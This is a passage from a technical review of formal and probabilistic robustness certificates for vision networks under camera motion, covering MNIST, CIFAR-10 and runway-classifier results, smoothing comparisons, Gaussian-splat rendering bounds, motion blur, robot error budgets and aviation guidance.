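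For in-plane rotations of 5 degrees, the new program took 7 seconds per MNIST digit, compared with 88 seconds for the method of Batten and colleagues. For each CIFAR-10 image, it took 99 seconds, compared with 910 for their method. At 20 degrees the speedup was smaller, and the bounds were up to 7% tighter.

### Results on digits, objects and traffic signs

Durand and colleagues evaluated networks from earlier VNN-COMP benchmarks on 100 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives the percentage of images that were labelled correctly and whose label provably stayed the same over the range.

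| Motion | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The share of images verified as robust was highest for roll and sideways motion. Under the flat-scene assumption, these motions are exactly a rotation and a shear of the picture, and Durand and colleagues point out that training often includes such changes. Deeper networks mostly had lower shares. Under yaw, the MNIST share fell from 25% with the smallest network to 15% and 7% with two deeper ones. A wider CIFAR-10 network had a share of 6%, but the verifier ran out of time on another 50 images, so the true share could be much higher.

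The zeros for GTSRB are probably due more to the network than to the task. Its weights and internal signals can only be −1 or 1, so a tiny change in the input can flip a signal completely. Kaulen and colleagues list its ordinary accuracy as 81.5%. At VNN-COMP 2025, the best verifier found 43 counterexamples in 45 pixel-noise tasks for this network and two related ones, and proved robustness in none. Verification was also slow, averaging 89 minutes, and 178 of the 600 attempts timed out.

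The share of certified MNIST digits falls steadily as the yaw range grows.

| Yaw up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues attribute the decline to the pixel curves, which are harder to approximate with a few lines over a longer range. They suggest dividing the range into shorter intervals and proving robustness on each. That would tighten the bounds, but it can't help where the network really fails, as it may well do at 10 degrees. The digit images did not come from a camera, so they had to choose a focal length. The formula's 72-degree limit suggests a value of about 43 pixels for a picture 28 pixels wide. A yaw of 10 degrees would then move the digit by 7.6 pixels. The margin around the digit is about 4 pixels, so part of it would leave the picture.

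Yaw brings into view a strip of the scene that the photograph does not show, and the main experiments fill it with black. For CIFAR-10 and yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, this certified 34% of images, while repeating the edge pixels or reflecting the picture certified 42%. At 5 degrees, all three methods certified between 7% and 9%. The certificates cover only pictures with these invented borders and do not extend to what a real camera would record in the strip.

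### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier for vision-based landing, which the conference version of their paper describes as the basis for the formulas. The classifier decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between continuing an approach and going around. It is a small ResNet trained on LARD, a public collection of runway images. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels because formal verification does not yet scale to larger ones, and they left out borderline cases, in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels.

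The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly, or 91%. Its training included random rotations, shifts and changes of perspective, but no method aimed at provable robustness. Of the correctly classified images, the program certified 16% under translations of 10 cm and 1% under rotations of one degree.

The result for translations is surprisingly low, given how little the picture should change. On a typical 3-degree approach, a camera 1 km from touchdown is about 52 m above the ground. Moving it 10 cm sideways shifts the ground at the bottom edge of the picture by 0.1 × 16/52, or 0.03 pixels, and the runway by less. Either the network is so extremely fragile that it often fails under this small shift, or the bounds were too loose, or the calculation assumed a camera much closer to the ground. Classifying a few hundred computed views of each image would show how often the network fails,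 and would take far less computation than the proofs.

### Why these results cannot be ranked against smoothing

Three published figures for yaw look comparable at first sight.

| Study | Yaw | Certified | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (2022) | up to 2.5° either way | 96.7% | ResNet-50 with a vote over moved views, MetaRoom |
| Hu and colleagues (2024) | up to 0.25° either way | 15.0% | ResNet-50 with a vote over noisy copies, MetaRoom |
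| Durand and colleagues | 0 to 1° | 76% | small network without a vote, MNIST |

Camera motion smoothing has by far the best results in the table, but almost everything else changes along with the method. MNIST has ten digits on a plain background, while MetaRoom has 20 household objects in a furnished room. A degree of yaw is a physical angle in MetaRoom, while on MNIST its size in pixels depends on the chosen focal length. The 2022 networks also trained on yawed views of the same objects, unlike the MNIST network.

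The certificates also apply to different kinds of classifier. The MNIST proof covers a network that runs once on each picture. The 96.7% figure is for a smoothed classifier that needs views from many poses for every prediction, and the ResNet-50 inside it has no certificate of its own. A deterministic verifier might prove little about that network, which has 50 layers and takes images with 43,200 values, whereas smoothing uses only the network's outputs.

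A fair comparison of direct certification and smoothing would use the same MetaRoom images and a network small enough for a verifier, and certify both the network itself and smoothed versions of it over the same ranges. It would report certified accuracy, computing time and the work needed for each prediction. The comparison by Hu, Liu and Zhao comes closest because it uses MetaRoom, but it reports an advantage only in computation and only at small radii.

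### Scenes with depth

A homography cannot describe how the image of a jar in front of a wall changes when the camera changes position. One way to extend deterministic bounds to such scenes is to start from a 3D model and bound the rendering. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this for Gaussian splats, a type of scene model that programs can learn from ordinary photographs. A splat scene consists of up to hundreds of thousands of soft blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To colour a pixel, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image, calculates how opaque each is at that pixel, and blends their colours from front to back.

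Their program, AbstractSplat, replaces each number in this calculation with linear bounds that hold for every camera pose in a given set. Calculating a blob's opacity is one of two steps that are hard to bound this way, because it involves inverting a matrix, and the usual formula divides by a quantity that may come close to zero. The program instead approximates the inverse with a series of multiplications and additions around a known matrix, and bounds the remaining error. In a small example, this reduced the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, compared with a range of 0.66 found by random sampling.

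The second difficulty is sorting the blobs by depth. If the camera's position is uncertain, any of several blobs might be in front, and adding up their possible contributions can make the computed pixel impossibly bright. AbstractSplat instead compares the blobs in pairs and dims each one by those that are nearer. With three blobs, this lowered the upper bound on a pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, close to the highest value found by sampling, 0.574.

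On full scenes the bounds are much looser. The table gives the average distance between each pixel's highest and lowest colour, on a scale where 1.73 means the bounds allow any colour. The sampled range comes from rendering random poses in the set, so the true range is at least that wide.

| Scene | Change of camera position | Time | Width of the bounds | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 0.1 on every axis | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
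| Garden | 0.05 on one axis | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 0.002 on every axis | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

For the bulldozer, 0.1 corresponds to 10 cm. Dividing the set of poses into more parts tightens the bounds but takes longer. For a scene with a pine tree, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the width of the bounds from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes. AbstractSplat ran 2 to 14 times faster than an earlier method for scenes made of triangles, and it also handles rotations, which that method could not. For larger translations, though, the earlier method often gave tighter bounds on average.

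Li and colleagues (2025) bound images but do not certify a classifier. Their bounds would rarely be tight enough to certify one if a verifier used them as separate intervals for each pixel. For comparison, one set of tasks at VNN-COMP 2025 let every colour value change by 1/255 in either direction, a width of 0.014 on the same scale. The best verifier proved only 125 of the 200 tasks, after the organisers of that benchmark had removed the easiest ones. But AbstractSplat calculates linear functions of the camera pose before it reduces them to intervals. Passing those functions to the verifier would preserve the links between pixels, as in the example with pixels a and b, and might let it prove more.

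Another approach replaces the renderer with a neural network and verifies it together with the network that processes its pictures. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent other conditions. A second network computes the steering from this picture. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so a verifier can divide the range of poses finely. The 60 tasks were to determine whether the steering stays close to a simple linear rule. Six of the seven verifiers solved them all, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. In a related benchmark, where a network estimates the distance to a vehicle in a generated picture, three verifiers solved all 21 tasks, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples. These proofs cover every picture that the generator can draw for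 the stated inputs. To apply the proofs to a real camera, one would have to show that the generator can draw the camera's pictures for those inputs.

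## What a classifier certificate means for a working robot

Suppose a wheeled robot stops in front of a table, classifies the object on it, and picks the object up if it is a rubber duck. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 votes certified the answer "duck" for every camera position up to 11.5 cm in front of or behind the planned one. The robot benefits from this only if it takes the same kind of vote while it works, keeps its camera within the certified range, and gets sharp pictures. To grasp the duck, it also needs the duck's position and a safe arm movement, which a class label doesn't provide.

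### Assessing a site and protecting a robot

The time needed to render views for camera motion smoothing matters less if engineers can do the rendering before the robot enters service. A robot with 200 planned stops would need 220,000 views, which would take about 13 hours on one computer at the 0.21 seconds per view in the comparison by Hu and colleagues (2024). Engineers can run this overnight and repeat it when the room changes. If a stop gets no certificate, they can move it, retrain the network or have the robot ask a person for help there.

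At every stop, the robot has to classify several rendered views and take a vote among the predictions. The simulated tests of Hu and colleagues (2022) used 100 views per prediction, which would take 21 seconds at the same speed. Ten views, as in their robot-arm experiment, would take about two seconds. A faster renderer would reduce these times, but the robot would still need an up-to-date point cloud. Pixel-wise smoothing avoids rendering during operation but has certified far fewer images.

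Using few views also weakens the guarantee. A certificate applies to the vote over all random motions, but the robot counts only a small sample. The duck's certified share is at least 87.6% at the planned position. After a shift of 5 cm it is still at least 74%, and a vote of 100 views almost never goes wrong. After a shift of 10 cm, the share may be as low as 56%. At 56%, "duck" fails to win more than half of 100 views about one time in eight, and more than half of ten views nearly half the time. Engineers who rely on votes with few views should therefore keep the expected motion well inside the certified radius.

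### Deriving the range from an error budget

The required range depends on how far the camera can be from the pose for which the certificate was computed. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* lists leftover calibration errors, mounting shifts and heat deformation as causes of drift in the fixed cameras of robot arms. A mobile robot adds localization error because it stops where it estimates the planned spot to be.

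The table gives a budget for the robot at the table. The values are invented for illustration.

| Source of error | Sideways | Yaw | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting and calibration | 2 mm | 0.2° | hard limit |
| Heat | 0.5 mm | 0.05° | hard limit |
| Vibration | 0.5 mm | 0.1° | largest swing |
| Localization, standard deviation 10 mm and 0.5° | 33 mm | 1.65° | 3.3 standard deviations |
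| Required range | 36 mm | 2.0° | sum |

The hard limits add up directly because all the errors could act in the same direction. Engineers often take the square root of the sum of squares instead, which would give 33 mm. That method suits independent errors that vary from one picture to the next, but a bracket that has slipped by 2 mm is still 2 mm off in every later picture.

Localization error has no hard limit, so engineers must decide how often it may exceed the range. If the error follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 3.3 standard deviations at about one stop in a thousand. If forward motion has the same budget as sideways motion, the camera leaves the range on at least one of the three axes at about three stops in a thousand at most. Improving localization would help most, since halving its error would reduce the sideways range from 36 mm to about 20 mm, while a perfect bracket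 would reduce it only to 34 mm.

The localization values must describe the camera, not the robot's base. If the camera sits 30 cm ahead of the robot's center of rotation, a heading error of 1.65° also moves the camera 9 mm sideways.

Both sums are within the ranges that Hu and colleagues (2022) tested, 5 cm and 2.5°. But the robot can be off in position and heading at once, and separate single-axis certificates do not cover that case. On a flat floor, the combined formula of camera motion smoothing does cover it, as long as σ is the same sideways and forwards. With σ at 5 cm and 2.5°, the worst combination in the budget lies at

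√((36/50)² + (36/50)² + (2.0/2.5)²) ≈ 1.30.

A certificate out to 1.30 needs a lower bound of 0.90 on the vote share, which takes about 925 of 1,000 votes. Keeping the share at 74% even for the worst combination, so that short votes remain reliable, takes about 986. The published MetaRoom experiments moved the camera along or about one axis at a time, so it is unknown how many images would reach either count.

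A crooked bracket or an uneven floor also adds pitch and roll, and the combined formula does not hold for these rotations. In MetaRoom, a pitch of only 0.15° moves the image by a pixel, so a stiff mounting reduces the problem, but the proof still does not cover any pitch or roll that remains.

### A guaranteed bound on the robot's position

A certified bound on the robot's position could replace the 3.3 standard deviations in the budget. However, "certifiable" often means something else in robotics. Barfoot (2026), in *Following a Unique Path*, uses it for methods that prove a computed solution, such as a pose estimate, is the best possible solution to an optimization problem. A pose estimate that is optimal in this sense can still be far from the true pose if the measurements are misleading.

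In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) instead compute a set of poses that must contain the true one. Their method needs a target of known shape made of flat pieces, such as a road sign or runway markings. It also uses an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness and which detects edges reliably. The images are black and white, with no grays.

Before the robot starts work, a program divides the possible poses into up to thousands of boxes. For each box, it calculates every pixel that the target could cover from any pose in the box. When a picture arrives, the program discards each box whose pixels cannot account for the picture. It then uses the positions of the target's corners to cut away parts of the remaining boxes. Every step keeps any pose it cannot rule out, so the program cannot discard the true pose.

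Ladner and colleagues tested the method on 100 random poses from a simulated landing, using three kinds of runway marking, and on 138 real pictures of a slow-moving-vehicle sign. The remaining set contained the true pose every time. The table gives averages.

| Target | Time per picture | Share of the pose space left |
|---|---|---|
| Runway number "30", simulated | 2.8 s | 0.16% |
| Runway letter "R", simulated | 2.1 s | 0.30% |
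| Runway stripes, simulated | 2.1 s | 0.64% |
| Vehicle sign, raw pictures | 3.4 s | 5.54% |
| Vehicle sign, after noise removal | 2.1 s | 1.17% |

The shares look small partly because the pose space has six dimensions. If a set shrinks equally along all six, a share of 1.17% still leaves 48% of the range on each axis. For the vehicle sign, where the position could vary by 1 (presumably a metre) on each axis, that is about half a metre. The actual sets do not shrink equally, but a bound of this size is far larger than the 33 mm in the budget. Ladner and colleagues suggest combining the bound with the set of positions the robot could have reached since the previous picture, which could make it tighter.

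The guarantee holds for every pose in the space if the target is clearly visible, its edges are never missing from the picture, and the number of wrong pixels stays below a limit. Ladner and colleagues set this limit at 1% of the image after looking at their recordings. Fog or a repainted sign could break these conditions, and the theorem provides no way to detect that.

### Blur during the exposure

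The certificate doesn't cover motion blur, which can occur even when the camera stays within its permitted range. A camera collects light for a short time, and if it moves during that time, the picture is an average of the views along its path. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a yaw of 30 degrees per second, the MetaRoom camera turns 0.3 degrees and smears the duck across two pixels. Driving sideways at half a metre per second smears it across 0.7 pixels.

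A classifier can be right on the sharp image from every pose along the camera's path and still be wrong on the motion-blurred image, which is the average of those sharp images. Suppose a network answers "duck" whenever the brightest pixel exceeds 0.6, and the scene is a white dot, with brightness 1, on black. The network answers "duck" for every sharp image. If the dot spends a third of the exposure on each of three pixels, each has a brightness of only about 0.33 in the blurred image, and the answer changes.

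Blur is less of a problem for the certificate when a robot smooths over real pictures. If vibration blurs the pictures in the same random way at every pose, only the vote shares change, and the certificate remains valid. The certificate no longer holds if the blur at the new pose differs from the blur during certification, for example because the robot is driving faster.

*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) presents a deterministic certificate for blur from camera shake. It describes blur by a kernel, a small grid of weights used to replace each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. For a diagonal blur over three pixels, the kernel gives each of the three a weight of 1/3.

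A variable z sets the strength of the blur, from 0 (sharp) to 1 (fully blurred). The centre pixel has weight 1 − 2z/3, and each of its two diagonal neighbours has weight z/3. At z = 0.5, a white pixel on black keeps 2/3 of its brightness and passes 1/6 to each neighbour. Each pixel's value changes exactly linearly with z, so the program can add the blur to the network as one more linear layer. A standard verifier then has a single unknown, z, and can split its range into shorter pieces where the bounds are too loose.

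An earlier method, by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, covered all possible blurs of a given size. It let each pixel independently take any value between the darkest and brightest in its neighbourhood. These bounds were so loose that, even with the smallest kernel, the method verified only 0% to 30% of images for small networks. It verified none on the networks used by Brückner and Lomuscio, whose own method certified most cases with small kernels and weak blur, and some with large kernels and strong blur.

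The certificate applies to the ordinary network, for one image, one blur direction and one kernel size, at every strength z in the range. A value of z = 0.5 describes a camera that spends two thirds of the exposure at the centre and a sixth at each end, not one that moves steadily over half the distance, so z does not measure the length of the blur. The same kernel also applies to the whole image. This describes a small yaw or pitch fairly well, but when the camera moves sideways, near objects blur more than far ones, and when it rolls, the edges blur more than the centre.

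Real shaking can also follow a curve. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) points out that ImageNet-C, a common test of classifiers on degraded photographs, includes motion blur only along straight lines. A good score on that test, or a certificate for one straight blur kernel, is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work with a camera on a rattling chassis.

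Certified training can make such certificates easier to obtain. The network learns from a bound on its worst error over a set of perturbations, not only from its errors on individual pictures. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (2026) applies this approach to perturbations such as blur from a shaking camera, which it describes as an obstacle to using vision models in critical applications.

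Blur can also increase the localization error in the budget. Many robots localize themselves by finding the same distinctive points, called keypoints, in different pictures. Blur distorts the picture around each keypoint and makes it harder to find again, so *SSMB* (Civera, 2026) presents a keypoint detector for blurred images. A robot that brakes hard may therefore misjudge its position at the same moment it misreads the object, so engineers should not treat the two errors as independent.

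### From a label to a position

To reach for an object, a robot arm needs its location as well as a label such as "duck". An object detector returns a box around each object, together with a class and a confidence score. Certifying a detector therefore means bounding its numerical outputs as well as guaranteeing the class.

Huang, Chu and colleagues did this in *COMMIT* (2025) for self-driving cars that combine a camera with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures a point cloud. The task was to detect the car in front when it turned on the spot or stood at a different distance. Turning the car in front changes both the camera image and the laser points.

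1. Choose closely spaced angles over the range, and compute the picture and the laser points at each one.
2. Add Gaussian noise to both inputs many times, with a different standard deviation for each sensor, and run the detector on every noisy copy.
3. Use the median of the results as the smoothed output, separately for the confidence and for each number that describes the box.
4. Bound how far the inputs at any angle can be from those at the nearest chosen angle: M_x for the picture and M_p for the laser points.

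A median can change only gradually as the noise cloud moves. At any angle in the range, the smoothed confidence is therefore at least the lowest value, over all the chosen angles, of the percentile

q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

If M_x is 0.3σ_x and M_p is 0.4σ_p, the root is 0.5 and q is 0.31. If 69% of the noisy copies at each chosen angle have a confidence of at least 0.8, the median confidence at every angle in between is also at least 0.8. The same argument gives an upper and a lower limit for each number that describes the box.

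In 62 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, Huang and colleagues certified rotations of up to 30 degrees (printed as 30% in the paper). The best results guaranteed a confidence of at least 0.8 in every scene. In 33 scenes (53%), they also guaranteed an overlap of at least 0.5 between the predicted box and the true one, measured as their shared volume divided by their combined volume. The paper reports the largest gain over single-sensor models as 53.23 points in its introduction but 48.39 points in its abstract.

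An overlap of 0.5 is a loose requirement for a robot that has to touch something. For a car 4 m long, a predicted box of the right size can be 1.3 m too far forward and still meet the requirement. A 10 cm duck could be 3.3 cm from where the detector places it. An engineer planning a grasp would do better to use the limits on the box's position instead of the overlap.

Each guarantee covers every angle in the range for one scene, up to a small error probability from sampling. It assumes that between two closely spaced angles, the input is never further from its starting point than it is at the ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it. They rotated the other car, not the camera, so the background stayed in place. Their theorem requires only a way to compute the changed inputs, so it could in principle cover a moved camera too. But in a scene with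 many edges and hidden surfaces, a colour may appear briefly between two poses and violate the assumption.

### From a picture to an arm movement

Robot policies don't need a separate classifier, but they can fail badly at new viewpoints. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* measures how far a small change in camera pose can alter the commanded movement. The main experiment used a simulated arm that puts a black bowl in a drawer and closes the drawer. The camera was off by up to 1 degree and 1 mm on every axis, with all errors in that range equally likely.

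The policy reduces its camera images to 32 numbers. A small network calculates the arm's next ten steps from these numbers, the arm's own state and the task. During training, a verifier bounds the actions that the small network can produce from a box of possible input values, and the training penalizes wide ranges of actions. This is practical because the image network stays fixed and is left out of the verifier's calculation. Including its many layers would make the bounds useless.

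The reported guarantee comes from a separate calibration on 200 starting situations. For each situation, the procedure draws a single random camera pose and records the largest change the pose causes in any commanded step, over 16 moments of the task. The radius is the second-largest of the 200 results. If a new situation and a new random pose come from the same distributions, the change stays within this radius with at least 99% probability.

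The new training reduced the median radius, in the units of the arm's commands, from 0.191 to 0.111. Training against the worst values that a search could find in the same box reduced it only to 0.138, and one of the three policies trained this way no longer did the task well enough. Task success must be checked alongside the radius, because a policy that ignored its camera would have a radius of zero. With the new training, the arm succeeded in 86% to 88% of fresh trials with the camera in place, and in 92% to 98% with the camera moved. Results on other tasks were weaker, and only three out of ten tasks had policies from the new training that succeeded at least 85% of the time.

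This guarantee leaves out different cases than a classifier certificate does. It covers 99% of random draws, so in the remaining 1% the arm's command may change by any amount. If a bracket bends by 0.9 degrees and stays bent, the pose no longer varies at random, so the 99% figure does not apply to that robot. The calibration also compares commands at fixed moments of the task. In use, one altered movement changes the situation the robot faces next and may cause further errors.

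A guarantee for every pose would require proving that the 32 numbers stay inside the box whenever the camera stays inside its range. Sampling cannot replace that proof, because in the experiment the box contained the sampled values in 76% to 100% of the test situations, depending on the training run. The proof would have to bound an image network over a range of camera poses. Deterministic verifiers face the same problem with classifiers and have solved it only for small networks or very small motions.

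### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has the most developed demands for this kind of evidence. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks developers to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and to show that the trained model remains stable and robust within it. In a roadmap published the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration treats models that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning in service. All the certificates discussed here apply to fixed models, and any retraining would void them.

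Neither document sets a certified radius or a required share of certified images. A range of camera poses fits naturally into the definition of an operational design domain, and an error budget can justify the range. The developer would then need a way to detect when the camera leaves it.

It is harder to get from certificates for single images to a failure rate. For large aeroplanes, regulators expect failures with catastrophic consequences less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence through tests alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Certificates reduce the testing needed because one proof covers many camera poses, but each proof still applies to only one scene. If a developer certified 1,000 randomly chosen runway approaches without exception, the result would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% of approaches could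 not be certified.

The runway classifier of Durand and colleagues is far from even that result, since only a small share of its images received certificates. But it only advises a pilot, who can check its output by looking out of the window. When a person or a second sensor can catch mistakes, the classifier may not have to meet the strictest target. Developers can then use certificates to find the landing approaches on which it most needs that check.
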